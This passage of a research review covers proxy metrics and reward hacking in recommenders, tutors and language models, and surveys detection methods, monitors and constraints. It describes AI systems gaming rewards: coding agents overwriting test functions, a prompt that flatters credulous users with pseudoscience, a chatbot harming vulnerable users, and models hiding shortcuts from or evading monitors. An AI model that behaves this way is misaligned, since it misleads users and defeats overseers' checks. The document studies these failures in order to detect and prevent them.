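| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% |
| Comparison based on advertisers' demand for each age group and area | −11.5% |

The answers got worse as the methods became more sophisticated. One likely reason is that advertisers limited how often the same person could hear an advert. People who listened all day used up the adverts meant for them and then heard fewer per hour. To an analyst without the experiment, it would look as though hearing fewer adverts had made them listen more.

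In the experiment, one more advert per hour raised the share of people paying for the version without adverts by 0.14 percentage points. The ordinary data wrongly suggested that more adverts would lower that share. Goli and colleagues point out that the wrong answer was also plausible, since adverts might stop people from forming a listening habit.

This experiment tested estimates of what adverts do, not a surrogate index, which needs an estimate of how the short measures relate to the long-run outcome. But unrecorded differences between people can make either kind of estimate wrong, and Sigerson and colleagues cite the Pandora results as a reason to expect bias in indexes built from ordinary usage data.

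A biased index can still be useful for decisions. For example, an index that doubles every effect still gets the direction of each effect right. Two organisations at the workshop reported that launch decisions based on their indexes usually matched those based on long-run outcomes, although participants cautioned that such checks often have too little data to detect a failure.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

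A company with many old experiments can avoid some of these problems by comparing how past changes affected each possible proxy and the long-run outcome. It can then choose the proxy for which these effects most closely tracked the effects on the outcome. Because each experiment assigned users to the change at random, differences in users' free time can't explain why some changes raised both the proxy and the outcome.

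Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-run outcome:

quality = alignment / √(1 + noise ratio)

Alignment is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. The noise ratio is the variance of random error in the proxy's measured effect, divided by the variance of its true effects across experiments. A good proxy therefore has to follow the outcome and be sensitive enough to register a change.

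The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose a video service can use completed series, with an alignment of 0.8, or clicks, with an alignment of 0.4. In a small experiment, the noise ratio is 8 for completed series and 0.5 for clicks. The quality is 0.8 / √9 = 0.27 for completed series and 0.4 / √1.5 = 0.33 for clicks, so clicks are the better choice. With 16 times as many users, both noise ratios shrink by a factor of 16. The qualities become 0.65 for completed series and 0.39 for clicks, so completed series is now much better.

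The method can also combine proxies, giving more weight to the well-aligned ones as an experiment grows. Tripuraneni and colleagues tried it on 307 A/B tests of a large recommender, starting from three proxies that experts had picked:

| Proxy | Share of tests with a significant result | Agreement score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second | 37% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Third | 17% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
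| Combination | 18% | 0.67 | 0.30 |

The agreement score rises when the proxy and the long-run outcome are both significant in the same direction, and falls when they are significant in opposite directions. The first proxy was usually right but rarely gave a clear result. The second often gave clear results but was less reliable. The combination of the two had the best agreement score and quality.

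Even so, a quality of 0.30 is low. A formula in the paper assumes that effects are normally distributed and centred on zero. Under that formula, the measured effect on such a proxy has the same sign as the true long-run effect only about 60% of the time. This is consistent with the workshop's view that reversals are rare, because most changes do almost nothing, and when the true effect is tiny, random error often determines the sign of the measured one. Companies avoid many of these mistakes by acting only on statistically significant results.

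Sometimes a company can measure the outcome it cares about during an experiment, but not precisely enough to base a decision on it alone. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) suggests using a weighted average of the proxy and that outcome, which the industry calls the north star. Under the settings of Chou's main simulation, the proxy gets 93% of the weight when each group has 1,000 users and 11% when each has 20,000. The proxy still matters at 11% because effects on it are ten times larger than effects on the north star in this simulation. A better proxy gets more weight and lets a company run more and smaller experiments, but the company is then more exposed if the proxy later fails.

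### Noise that looks like agreement

Past experiments can make a useless proxy look good. Suppose a company runs hundreds of tests in which both groups get the same product. By chance, one group will sometimes have more of the enthusiastic users, who click more and stay longer. Groups with more clicks will therefore tend to have better retention, and clicks will look like a good proxy even though none of the tests changed the product.

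*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows that the covariance a company observes across its experiments is the true covariance plus a term from this shared noise. That term shrinks as each experiment gets more users, but running more experiments of the same size doesn't reduce it.

The noise can hide a negative relationship. Suppose many past changes were clickbait, so the true covariance between effects on clicks and retention is −0.5. If shared noise adds 1, the company observes +0.5. Running more experiments of the same size would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. With four times as many users in each experiment, the noise term would fall to 0.25 and the company would observe −0.25, which has the right sign.

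A simple remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, and to measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. If the first half happens to contain more enthusiasts, they can't affect the outcome measured in the second. Bibaut and colleagues use a more efficient version that leaves out one user at a time. Analysts can also estimate the noise and subtract it. In a simulated example by Tripuraneni and colleagues, a true correlation of 0.2 looks like 0.53 before correction.

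Subtracting the noise gives a better estimate for each proxy, but it can make the best proxy harder to pick. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) gives an example with two proxies. The true covariance with the outcome is 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, and noise adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B. Subtracting the noise cuts A's lead from 0.8 (2.0 against 1.2) to 0.2 (1.0 against 0.8), but the uncertainty from having a limited number of experiments stays the same. The company would need 16 times as many experiments to be as sure of choosing A as it was before the correction.

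Provenzano, who works at the online retailer Zalando, compared methods for ranking 69 candidate proxies, using an archive of 262 experiments. In simulations based on the archive, a mild correction put two candidates in the right order 85% of the time, compared with 82% for the uncorrected method and 64% for the strongest correction. The methods ranked in nearly the same order on real experiments kept aside for checking, though no single difference was statistically significant.

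The uncorrected method works only if proxies that correlate with the outcome *across customers* also correlate with it *across changes*. This was true in this archive but would not be in one full of clickbait, where people who click more stay longer even though changes that raise clicks drive people away. So a company that suspects its teams of chasing clicks has the most to gain from correcting for the noise.

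### Groups in which the proxy fails

A proxy that works on average may still fail for some users. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes dividing users into groups and checking the proxy's effect in each one. It calls a group "fragile" if that effect has the opposite sign to the long-run effect across all users.

Amudala tried the check on advertising data divided into 50 simulated experiments and short-video app data divided into 30. The best proxy was fragile in 13% of the group results for advertising and 68% of those for video. Yet its overall direction was right in every advertising experiment and 97% of the video ones. If two-thirds of the video groups moved the wrong way and the overall direction was still right, either the remaining groups must have had much larger effects or many of the small groups' results were noise. Amudala acknowledges that some of the flips may be due to chance.

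A more basic problem with the definition is that it compares the proxy in each group with the long-run effect on all users. Suppose a change drives away the heaviest users, whose viewing time falls at once, but benefits everyone else by more. The proxy correctly reflects the heavy users' loss, yet PROXIMA counts them as a fragile group because the overall long-run effect is positive. To find groups in which the proxy is wrong, analysts would have to compare it with each group's own long-run outcome.

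The main result, 98.4% agreement with decisions made with perfect knowledge of the long run, is also weak evidence. All but one of the 80 simulated changes should have been launched, so a team that launched everything would have scored just as well. Choosing the proxy by plain correlation led to the same decisions.

Checking each group separately is still a good idea. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to give harmful advice to the 2% of users who rewarded it, and an average over all users would barely have changed. A check by group would have caught this only if someone had separated out the vulnerable users and measured something other than their ratings, which went up.

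### When the proxy becomes the target

All of these methods learn from past changes, which people usually made for some reason other than raising the proxy. A workshop participant described how this can go wrong. A company finds that, in its past experiments, changes that brought more users back on day 7 also brought more back on day 60. A team then sets out to raise the day-7 figure and does so by sending a notification every seven days.

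Suppose that in past experiments each extra percentage point of users returning on day 7 was associated with an extra 0.8 points on day 60. The notification brings back 5 points more users on day 7, so the company predicts a gain of 4 points on day 60. But the changes in those experiments had brought more users back on day 7 by making the product more useful, which also brought them back later. The notification doesn't make the product more useful, so the gain on day 60 could easily be zero, or negative if people get tired of the reminders and switch them off.

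Better statistics would not have prevented this mistake, because the 0.8 was correct for the changes it came from. A larger archive would have made the figure more precise, and splitting the users would have removed any shared noise from it. In the earlier example of ten hours of study, quiz scores also tracked knowledge perfectly until a program could change how students divided their time.

Ordinary A/B testing can lead to the same result, as it did with the cramming tutor, because well-timed notifications are much easier to produce than a better product. The company's newer changes will then look less and less like the ones it used to validate the proxy. Workshop participants generally agreed that an index works well only for the kind of changes it was built from, and that it can go out of date even for those.

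They also agreed that a company can't validate an index without some long experiments, and that even a few are very valuable. For this failure, the choice of experiments matters as much as the number. A company that followed only its ordinary product improvements for a year would probably find that the day-7 figure still worked. To detect the failure, it would also have to follow the changes that raised the figure most, including the notifications.

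## How can reward hacking on a proxy be detected?

A company that kept tracking its day-7 notification would discover the failure on day 60 at the earliest. A team that retrains its system every week needs to know sooner, and it can't find out from the proxy.

Suppose tutoring programs at two schools each raise the average quiz score from 75 to 90, one by teaching better and the other by cramming. If both schools record only quiz scores, their records are identical, so no method that uses only those records can distinguish the two programs. A steep rise might justify a closer look, but much better teaching would also produce one.

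Every detection method therefore uses information from outside the proxy. This information can come from another measurement, altered copies of the same work, written instructions and reasoning, or the numbers inside a model.

### A second measurement

The simplest way to detect reward hacking is to measure something besides the proxy. Bing, for example, could have tracked how long users stayed on a result as well as how many queries they made. Long-run experiments add a later measurement, and the Reward Hacking Severity Index for the simulated Python tutor adds a count of broken teaching rules. The extra evidence helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI, for instance, released its GPT-4o update even though expert testers felt something was off.

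Programming is a good area for comparing such checks because people can usually establish whether a program works. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems on which they could easily cheat by writing the expected test answers into their programs or editing the test files. It compared three detectors with human review: extra tests that the agent never saw, a language model that judged the work, and a check for edited test files. The language model was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and the unseen tests added very little.

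That result probably depends on the kind of hack. If a program lists the test answers, a careful reader can see the cheating in the code. But the exercises in a cramming session look like any other exercises, and a record of clicks doesn't show which readers regretted clicking. A better judge wouldn't help in those cases, because the material it reads doesn't contain evidence of the hack.

### Changing what shouldn't matter

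Another approach is to change something that should not affect the score and see whether the score changes. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, call this an evaluator stress test. The evaluator is whatever produces the score, such as a language-model judge or a simulator's reward function. The test varies a feature that a system could exploit, such as an answer's formatting or a bug in the simulated physics. A separate check tests whether the altered version still means the same thing. If it does, the score should stay about the same.

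Suppose a judge gives an old chatbot's answers an average of 6.5 out of 10 and a new chatbot's answers an average of 8. If both average 6 after someone removes the headings and bold type, the new chatbot's entire 1.5-point gain came from formatting.

The January 2026 revision, which replaces the July 2025 version and its figures, reports that the test had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from 15 reinforcement learning environments. That means about four in five of its alarms were correct, and it caught about four in five of the hacks. On 1,200 labelled examples from language models, precision was 74.2% and recall 78.6%, and warning signs appeared before quality declined.

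Those precision figures would be lower where hacking is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of 1,000 episodes contain a hack. At the reported rates for reinforcement learning, the test would catch 245 of them and raise 68 false alarms among the 700 episodes without one. If only 20 of 1,000 episodes contained a hack, the same test would catch 16 and raise about 95 false alarms, so about 15% of its alarms would be correct. A company could still use the test to choose which episodes people should check, but not to penalize every episode it flags.

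A stress test also requires an evaluator that can score the same work again. A reward model can do this easily. For example, Meta could have deleted the goodbyes from its chatbot's replies and checked how far the predicted number of hearts fell. But a student can't take the same quiz twice as if for the first time. Rewording the questions would show whether the student had memorised the answers, but not whether they had crammed.

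The tester also has to think of the right change. Shihab and colleagues had to redesign their alterations when they moved from reinforcement learning environments to language models. At Meta, a tester who removed headings and exclamation marks but didn't think to remove goodbyes would have missed the exploit involving goodbyes.

### An exploit in plain English

A developer who doesn't know which exploit to look for could let an optimiser find it in a form people can read. Training normally stores what a model has learned in billions of numerical weights. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) optimised the written instructions in the model's system prompt instead of its weights.

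The method uses two language models. One carries out a batch of tasks under the current instructions, and the other reads the answers and their rewards and writes new instructions. If the new instructions earn more reward on the same batch, they join a pool of candidates for further revision. The developer ends up with the highest-scoring instructions, written in ordinary English.

Biddulph and Carroll tried this on three tasks with a flawed reward:

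- In a multiple-choice test, half the questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for following the hint.
- In a simulation of user feedback, people asked whether a delusional idea was true. A summary of their past conversations showed whether they trusted AI or were sceptical of it. The model earned reward for agreeing with trusting users and for giving sceptical ones a sensible answer.
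- In a word game, the model had to list possible faults in its own solution. The grader read that list, so an honest list could lower the score.

The best instructions for the user-feedback task told the model to work out from past conversations whether the user was a "Believer" or a "Skeptic". It was to agree enthusiastically with Believers, citing quantum physics or parapsychology, and tell Skeptics that there was no credible evidence. The model followed these instructions for 92% of trusting users. The proxy reward was 0.83 and the true reward 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot to encourage harmful behaviour only in vulnerable users, there was no such written plan to find.

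For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll also trained the same model by conventional reinforcement learning and read the reasoning it wrote before each answer. Among word-game models that hacked often, the written instructions described the hack in 93% of cases, while the reasoning of the conventionally trained models described it in only 1%. The gap was smaller in the user-feedback task, where the reasoning revealed the hack in 45% of cases among the models that hacked most. A stronger judge reading the same reasoning would have put that figure at about 75%.

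The 93% comes from runs in which the researchers had told the second model to look for ways to exploit the reward. Without that request, the optimiser found the exploit much less often in the word game and the user-feedback task. In the word game, only one run without the request produced frequent hacking, and its instructions described the hack 32% of the time. So instructions that don't describe a hack are weak evidence that a reward is safe, particularly if nobody asked the optimiser to look for exploits.

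False alarms were rare in those two tasks, where the judge flagged only 4% or 5% of the instructions that led to little or no hacking. In the multiple-choice test it flagged 54% of such instructions, mostly because they told the model to follow a hint but the model often didn't.

An exploit in plain English is also easy to delete. The researchers had another model remove the offending instructions and keep the rest. In the user-feedback task, for example, this left a policy of giving everyone the sensible answer. Across the three tasks, the deletions lowered the proxy reward and raised the true reward. These are the averages for the word game:

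| Instructions | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| As optimised | 0.39 | 47% |
| After removing a hack that the editor knew about | 0.49 | 25% |
| After removing anything that looked like a hack | 0.41 | 43% |

In the last row, the editing model had only a general definition of reward hacking. It left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it had no information that every user would ask for a critique. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. A person who knew the product would probably do better than the editing model, and a single set of instructions is short enough to read in full.

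The method can miss a hack that a model already uses without being told to, because the instructions can earn the reward without describing it. All three tasks had simple hacks that required no reasoning, and more complicated hacks may be just as easy to find by reading the model's reasoning. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as conventional training, so some of what training teaches a model may never appear in a prompt.

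### Inside the reward model

A developer who already has a reward model may find evidence of hacking in its activations, the long list of numbers the model computes from a reply before reducing them to one score. Two replies can get the same score for quite different reasons, and the developer may still be able to tell them apart by their activations.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other to detect replies that exploit the reward model. A language model called the Hacker learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A small classifier called the Auditor reads the reward model's activations and estimates the probability that a reply is genuinely good. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor catches an exploit, so it learns less obvious ones, and the Auditor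 then trains on those.

The Auditor needs examples of good and bad replies. The good ones are replies that human annotators preferred and that the researchers also checked against task-specific measures of the truth. The bad ones are Hacker replies that score higher than the preferred reply but don't differ from the rejected reply in the way the preferred one does.

The researchers tested the finished Auditor on 500 genuine replies and 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model's average scores were almost the same, 0.91 for the genuine replies and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor averaged 0.89 and 0.21.

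Beigi and colleagues then froze the Auditor and trained a new model on an adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = reward × (Auditor's probability)^γ

where a larger γ punishes suspicious replies more. With γ at 2 and the averages above, a genuine reply earns 0.91 × 0.89² = 0.72 and an exploit earns 0.89 × 0.21² = 0.04. The two had been practically equal before the adjustment.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three small models they tried:

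| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's replies | Training with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Length of reply, in tokens (pieces of words) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game their tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The Auditor prevented nearly all of the sycophancy that training would have added, and helpfulness in the sycophancy task hardly changed, at 78.6, compared with 79.2 under ordinary training. The Auditor did not reduce the original rate of sycophancy, which was a third of answers, and programs still gamed their tests almost five times as often as before training.

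The Auditor's accuracy is less clear. Beigi and colleagues report that it misjudges about 4% of genuine replies and 7% of exploits in the length task. With those error rates, it would rate a random genuine reply above a random exploit at least 89% of the time (0.956 × 0.932), but elsewhere they report 79% for the same measure. The two results must come from different tests, and the lower one may be closer to what a developer would see on less carefully selected replies.

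An Auditor trained on one kind of hack could recognise some other kinds. One trained on sycophancy ranked length examples correctly about 75% of the time, and one trained on length did about as well on sycophancy. Transfer to or from code gaming was only slightly better than chance, at 55% to 62%. A developer therefore can't assume that an Auditor will recognise a new kind of exploit.

Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that the Auditor may miss failures that come from the preference data. This limitation matters a great deal for products that train on users' reactions. At Meta, users gave more hearts to messages containing "bye". A reward model that favours goodbyes is therefore predicting hearts correctly, and its activations may show nothing unusual. The Auditor could learn to flag goodbyes only if someone supplied examples of good replies chosen by a standard other than hearts.

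### When the detector becomes part of the reward

Once a developer uses a detector to adjust rewards, the detector becomes part of the proxy, and the system can also raise its reward by avoiding detection.

In an open coding benchmark, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was trained on programming problems with a loophole. The model could replace run_tests(), the function that checked each solution, with its own version. Nobody told the model about the loophole, and it almost never used it before training. It discovered the loophole within about 100 training steps and eventually exploited it in 79% of its answers.

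The paper compared three ways of stopping this. A penalty reduces the reward for answers that a monitor flags. Screening drops those answers from training, so the model learns nothing from them. *Inoculation prompting* asks the model to cheat during training and removes the request afterwards, in the hope that the model will associate cheating with the request.

With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced hacking to about zero, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. The model also solved more problems than one trained without any loophole. Screening worked slightly less well because it removed only answers that passed only by cheating. Answers that solved the problem but also replaced the test function stayed in training, so the model kept the habit of replacing it.

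Real monitors make mistakes. When the authors gave the monitor random errors and an accuracy of 90%, one of the three penalty runs ended in substantial hacking. A correct answer earned 3 points plus 0.5 for its format, and so did a hack that went unnoticed. A detected hack lost the 3 points, so the average hack earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong answer earned 0.5, so hacking was still the better choice on problems the model couldn't solve. A penalty above 3.33 would have reversed this, since 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.33 is about 0.5.

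A less accurate monitor can protect better than a more accurate one if its mistakes are mostly false alarms rather than missed hacks. A classifier that read the model's activations was only 80% accurate during training, yet penalties based on it reduced hacking to zero. A language-model judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks, and penalties based on it also gave some protection. Its false alarms made the model learn less programming. When the same judge was used for screening, two of three runs ended in hacking.

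Inoculation prompting was less reliable. In some runs the model hacked little once the request to hack was removed, but in others it had learned the hacking almost completely. The wording that best prevented hacking also reduced programming ability the most.

The model may have learned to evade some monitors. In the runs that ended in hacking, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training. In one of these runs, the answers became unusually long, and the judge was worse at judging long answers. Three runs of each version were too few to establish that evasion caused the drop.

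*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a clearer case in a much larger model. During one training run, Google accidentally penalised shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Even a perfect reader of the reasoning would have missed more than one shortcut in three, up from about one in nine. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

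These results may differ because the developers penalised different things. In the coding benchmark, the monitor checked for the hack itself, so a model could avoid the penalty only by not hacking or by disguising its code. At Google, the developers penalised the reasoning, so a model could avoid the penalty just by not mentioning the shortcut.

The obvious precaution, keeping one detector out of training and using it only for checking, may not be enough to keep that detector reliable. In the preliminary experiments reported in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, training against a language-model monitor could make a separate classifier of the model's activations less reliable, and training against the classifier could do the same to the monitor. A company can also make a detector less reliable without training on it. If it builds twenty versions of a chatbot and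 releases the one that triggers the fewest alarms, it is selecting partly for versions whose reward hacking the detector misses.

### What clicks and quiz scores leave out

Most of these methods require something that a tutoring program or recommender may not have:

| Method | What it requires | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Second measurement | Another outcome, for at least some users | Schools, search engines, recommenders and coding agents |
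| Evaluator stress test | An evaluator that can score altered copies of the same work | Reinforcement learning environments and language-model tasks |
| Prompt optimisation | A language model that follows written instructions, and a reward for each attempt | A multiple-choice test, a word game and simulated user feedback |
| Reward auditing | Access to the inside of a fixed reward model, and verified examples of good work | Sycophancy, long replies and code gaming in small language models |
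| Penalties or screening | A monitor that can recognise a hack in a single answer | Programming problems |

Checking the proxy against a second measurement is the only detection method with a track record on real tutors and recommenders. Among the other methods, the work with simulated user feedback comes closest, but language models generated the users' reactions.

Some of the methods could transfer fairly easily. Staff at the Dutch tutoring company that chose among 20 sets of written instructions can already read those instructions, and a teacher could object to a set that told the chatbot to give answers away. An Auditor could read the activations of a recommender model that predicts clicks, but it would still need examples of articles that served their readers well. Clicks can't supply those, so the company running the recommender would have to ask readers or follow them for longer, at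 least for a small sample.

A program that records only right and wrong answers offers the fewest ways to detect reward hacking. There is no text to judge, and often no large model to inspect. Penalties and screening wouldn't help either, because cramming is a pattern across days of practice and no single exercise is a hack. To detect it, the school would have to give some of its students a later test.

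## Do extra measures or fixed rules prevent reward hacking?

A school that gives its students a later test could add the results to the tutoring program's reward. Adding a second measure doesn't always help much, though. In SmartTutor, an agent with half its reward weight on mastery still used nearly a third of its actions for encouragement. At Meta, a weight of only 0.1 on hearts made a chatbot say goodbye nearly three times as often. Designers can also set limits that the system must stay within, even if breaking them would earn more reward.

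### Weights and limits

Suppose a tutor can offer a student either a game or a lesson, with these invented values:

| Activity | Engagement | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 10 | 0 |
| Lesson | 4 | 3 |

If the reward is engagement plus learning, the game scores 10 and the lesson scores 7. Tripling the weight on learning raises the lesson's score to 13 and leaves the game's at 10. But if the company then makes the game twice as engaging, the game scores 20, and the tutor offers only the game. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one measure can make up for any loss on another.

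Now suppose the tutor maximises engagement under the constraint that students gain at least 2 units of learning per activity on average. Two-thirds of the activities then have to be lessons, however engaging the game becomes. Average engagement is 6 with the original game and about 9.3 with the improved one.

Constraints have weaknesses too. They don't reward learning above the limit, so a third of the tutor's activities are still games. Somebody also has to decide that 2 units are enough. And the limit applies only to measured learning, so if the program counts a copied answer as learning, the tutor can meet the limit by giving students the answers.

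### Unlocking concepts

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, applied constraints to a tutor that maximises engagement. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It unlocks a concept once the student has mastered its prerequisites, as in SmartTutor, but with a threshold of 0.7 in the main experiments.
2. It picks an unlocked concept and records the engagement, along with three costs that match SmartTutor's other constraints: too little progress, too little mental effort, and engagement without learning.
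3. After a session, it shifts the policy towards actions that earned a lot of engagement after subtracting each cost multiplied by a price.
4. It raises the price of any cost that is over its limit and lowers the others, though never below zero.

In symbols, the last step is

new price = max(0, old price + β × (cost − limit))

where β sets the size of the adjustment. In the example of the game and the lesson, a price of 2 per unit of learning makes the two equally attractive, and the improved game raises that price to about 5.3. A designer who uses a weighted sum has to guess this number in advance. The algorithm keeps adjusting it.

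A simpler approach is to train the tutor without limits and block forbidden actions afterwards. Olukola and Rahimi prove that this can do worse than training within the limits. In their smallest experiment, a hack that broke a limit earned a reward of 1, while honest teaching earned 0.6. The agent trained without limits learned to choose the hack 99.9% of the time. When the hack was blocked, it did almost nothing, and its average reward fell to 0.0005. An agent trained within the limit learned to teach and earned 0.6.

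The proof assumes that the filter can't switch to an action that the trained policy no longer takes. A filter that replaced the hack with a permitted lesson would also earn 0.6 here, so the result is a warning about filters too crude to make that switch.

A longer experiment, with five concepts in a chain, gave a more mixed result. The filtered policy earned 2.94, the most a tutor could earn in that setting without hacking. MC-CPO earned 3.54, but it chose the hack 30% of the time, and those hacks account for all of its extra reward. However, by the paper's cost figures, about 47% of MC-CPO's steps taught something new, compared with 26% for the filtered policy, which never had to learn which lessons were useful.

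### Two real datasets, simulated students

Olukola and Rahimi also used records from two mathematics platforms, Junyi Academy in Taiwan and a Chinese platform whose dataset is called XES3G5M. From each they built a map of 14 concepts and their prerequisites, then trained tutors in a simulator based on it. The table compares the ordinary agent with MC-CPO:

| Measure | Junyi Academy | XES3G5M |
|---|---|---|
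| Engagement reward | 30.21 → 29.27 | 34.64 → 32.26 |
| Mastery gain per session | 0.729 → 0.862 (+18.3%) | 0.796 → 1.226 (+54.0%) |
| Cost: too little progress | 0.674 → 0.707 | 0.917 → 0.877 |
| Cost: too little mental effort | 12.378 → 12.378 | 19.019 → 9.693 |
| Cost: engagement without learning | 23.920 → 22.283 | 27.138 → 22.564 |
| MC-CPO runs that met all three limits | 0% | 20% |

A constraint should trade a small loss of engagement for a larger gain in mastery, but it protects students only if the training method can enforce it. The algorithm mostly failed to keep within its limits, even though they were not strict. Each limit was 90% of the ordinary agent's cost, with a tolerance of 10%, so cutting a cost by 1% was enough (0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99). On the Junyi map, one cost didn't change and another rose by 5%.

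In the XES3G5M results, the ordinary agent's reward and costs match those from an earlier, purely simulated course to every digit reported, although that course had 15 concepts and this one has 14. Such a match seems unlikely if the XES3G5M data had much influence on the simulation, so the 54% gain is weak evidence about that platform.

The comparison with weighted sums is also weak. Olukola and Rahimi trained an agent whose reward subtracted two of the costs, and its results were identical to the ordinary agent's on both maps. They explain that the penalty was too small to matter. Yet one of those costs, engagement without learning, had a penalty weight of 1 and added up to more than three-quarters of the engagement reward. A penalty that large should have changed the results at least slightly, even if only by chance.

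### Correct answers without a mastery gain

Real students answered correctly but showed no gain in mastery in 26.5% of the Junyi interactions and 3.1% of those on XES3G5M. Olukola and Rahimi take this as confirmation that the pattern behind reward hacking occurs in deployed tutoring systems.

The Junyi figure is 90,485 of 340,988 interactions, and those 340,988 are about 2% of the 16.2 million in the full dataset. An interaction counts as engagement without learning if the answer was correct and the platform didn't upgrade the student's level. But a student may need several correct answers to earn an upgrade. If it takes five, the first four count even when the student is learning steadily. In an older Junyi dataset, Khan Academy's algorithm determined when a student had become proficient, and *EduQate* (2024) used the number of attempts before that point as data. Students who already know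 the material will also answer correctly without an upgrade.

On XES3G5M, the researchers estimated mastery from the answers themselves, giving each new answer a weight of 0.08, so a correct answer raises an estimate from 0.50 to 0.54. Under that rule, nearly every correct answer should count as a gain. This probably explains the low 3.1% better than any difference between the students. Neither percentage measures how often students failed to learn.

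The Junyi figure shows that correct answers and upgrades are different signals, so a tutor rewarded for one could neglect the other. We can't tell from it whether any tutor did, because the records include no comparison between a tutor trained on correct answers and one trained on anything else.

Olukola and Rahimi tested whether errors in the mastery estimate would weaken MC-CPO by adding random noise to the estimate after training. The tutor's reward fell by less than 0.4%. But random noise is an easier problem than consistent overestimation. A tutor that gives away answers raises the estimate, and the rule would then unlock concepts the student isn't ready for. Olukola and Rahimi also point out that slower learners would have fewer concepts to choose from for longer.

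### What platforms have added to ranking

Social media platforms have much more experience with extra measures. They usually add them to the weighted sum that ranks posts in the feed, as terms for a post's quality or a user's predicted answer to a survey about it. Cunningham and colleagues report that workshop participants generally believed that many types of quality rating increase long-term retention.

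One such rating is based on who engages with a post. In a 2020 study, Facebook found that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher in quality than those that appealed to one side. This rating gives less credit to an insult that only one side enjoys, even if it gets a lot of replies.

Platforms also use something closer to a fixed rule. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to move political posts up the feed, so no number of predicted comments could make up for a post's other faults. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) proposes a more selective rule for X, a gate that stops some patterns of predicted engagement from counting as evidence of quality. X could apply this rule without deciding which posts are false. It could also add a content classifier, with a small weight so that its mistakes do little damage.

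A platform can learn things from surveys that it can't learn from clicks, and it can survey a random sample of users so that the heaviest users don't dominate the results. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the use of surveys in recommendation as "far from pervasive". In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

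Several platforms had at least one survey model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention, but other survey questions showed no such link. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using surveys in ranking improves retention.

Users can also say what they want through controls such as "see less like this", but on most platforms only a few percent use them. The rest aren't necessarily content. When people had to turn on a setting that hid like counts, 0.72% did, according to an internal Meta document, but 35% kept it on when it was the default.

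Even rare complaints can be useful. In 2022, Facebook trained a model to predict when someone would dismiss a post and used it in ranking. Ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. But people also report posts to harm rivals or promote a cause, so some platforms limit how much these signals count.

It is much harder to show that such changes make people better off than that they improve feeds. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a large change meant to favour "meaningful social interactions", and found no difference in general well-being between users who had the change and users kept without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues caution that such experiments can miss effects on society, or on the people who write the posts.

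### Asking users whether they will return

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey question that asks how well a video matches the user's interests. When Meta's earlier rules picked a video as one that interested the user, they were right 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers was right 63.2% of the time, so more than a third of its picks were still wrong.

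In a test with more than 10 million users, the new model raised engagement by 5.2% and the number of high survey ratings by 5.4%. The survey result is partly circular because the company trained the model to predict answers to the same kind of question. An independent measure, such as whether people regretted watching, would be better evidence.

For the other question, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, asked people who had just seen a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The survey appeared at random, even after videos that people had skipped, and the researchers reweighted the answers to account for differences between people who responded and people who didn't.

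Knowing someone's answer raised the accuracy of predictions about whether they would return the next day from 78% to 83%, and from 73% to 76% among people with little history on the platform. Asking whether the video was worth their time or matched their interests did not significantly improve the predictions. Yet Meta reports that its interest model improved retention. Both results can be true, because a question may help choose videos without predicting who will return.

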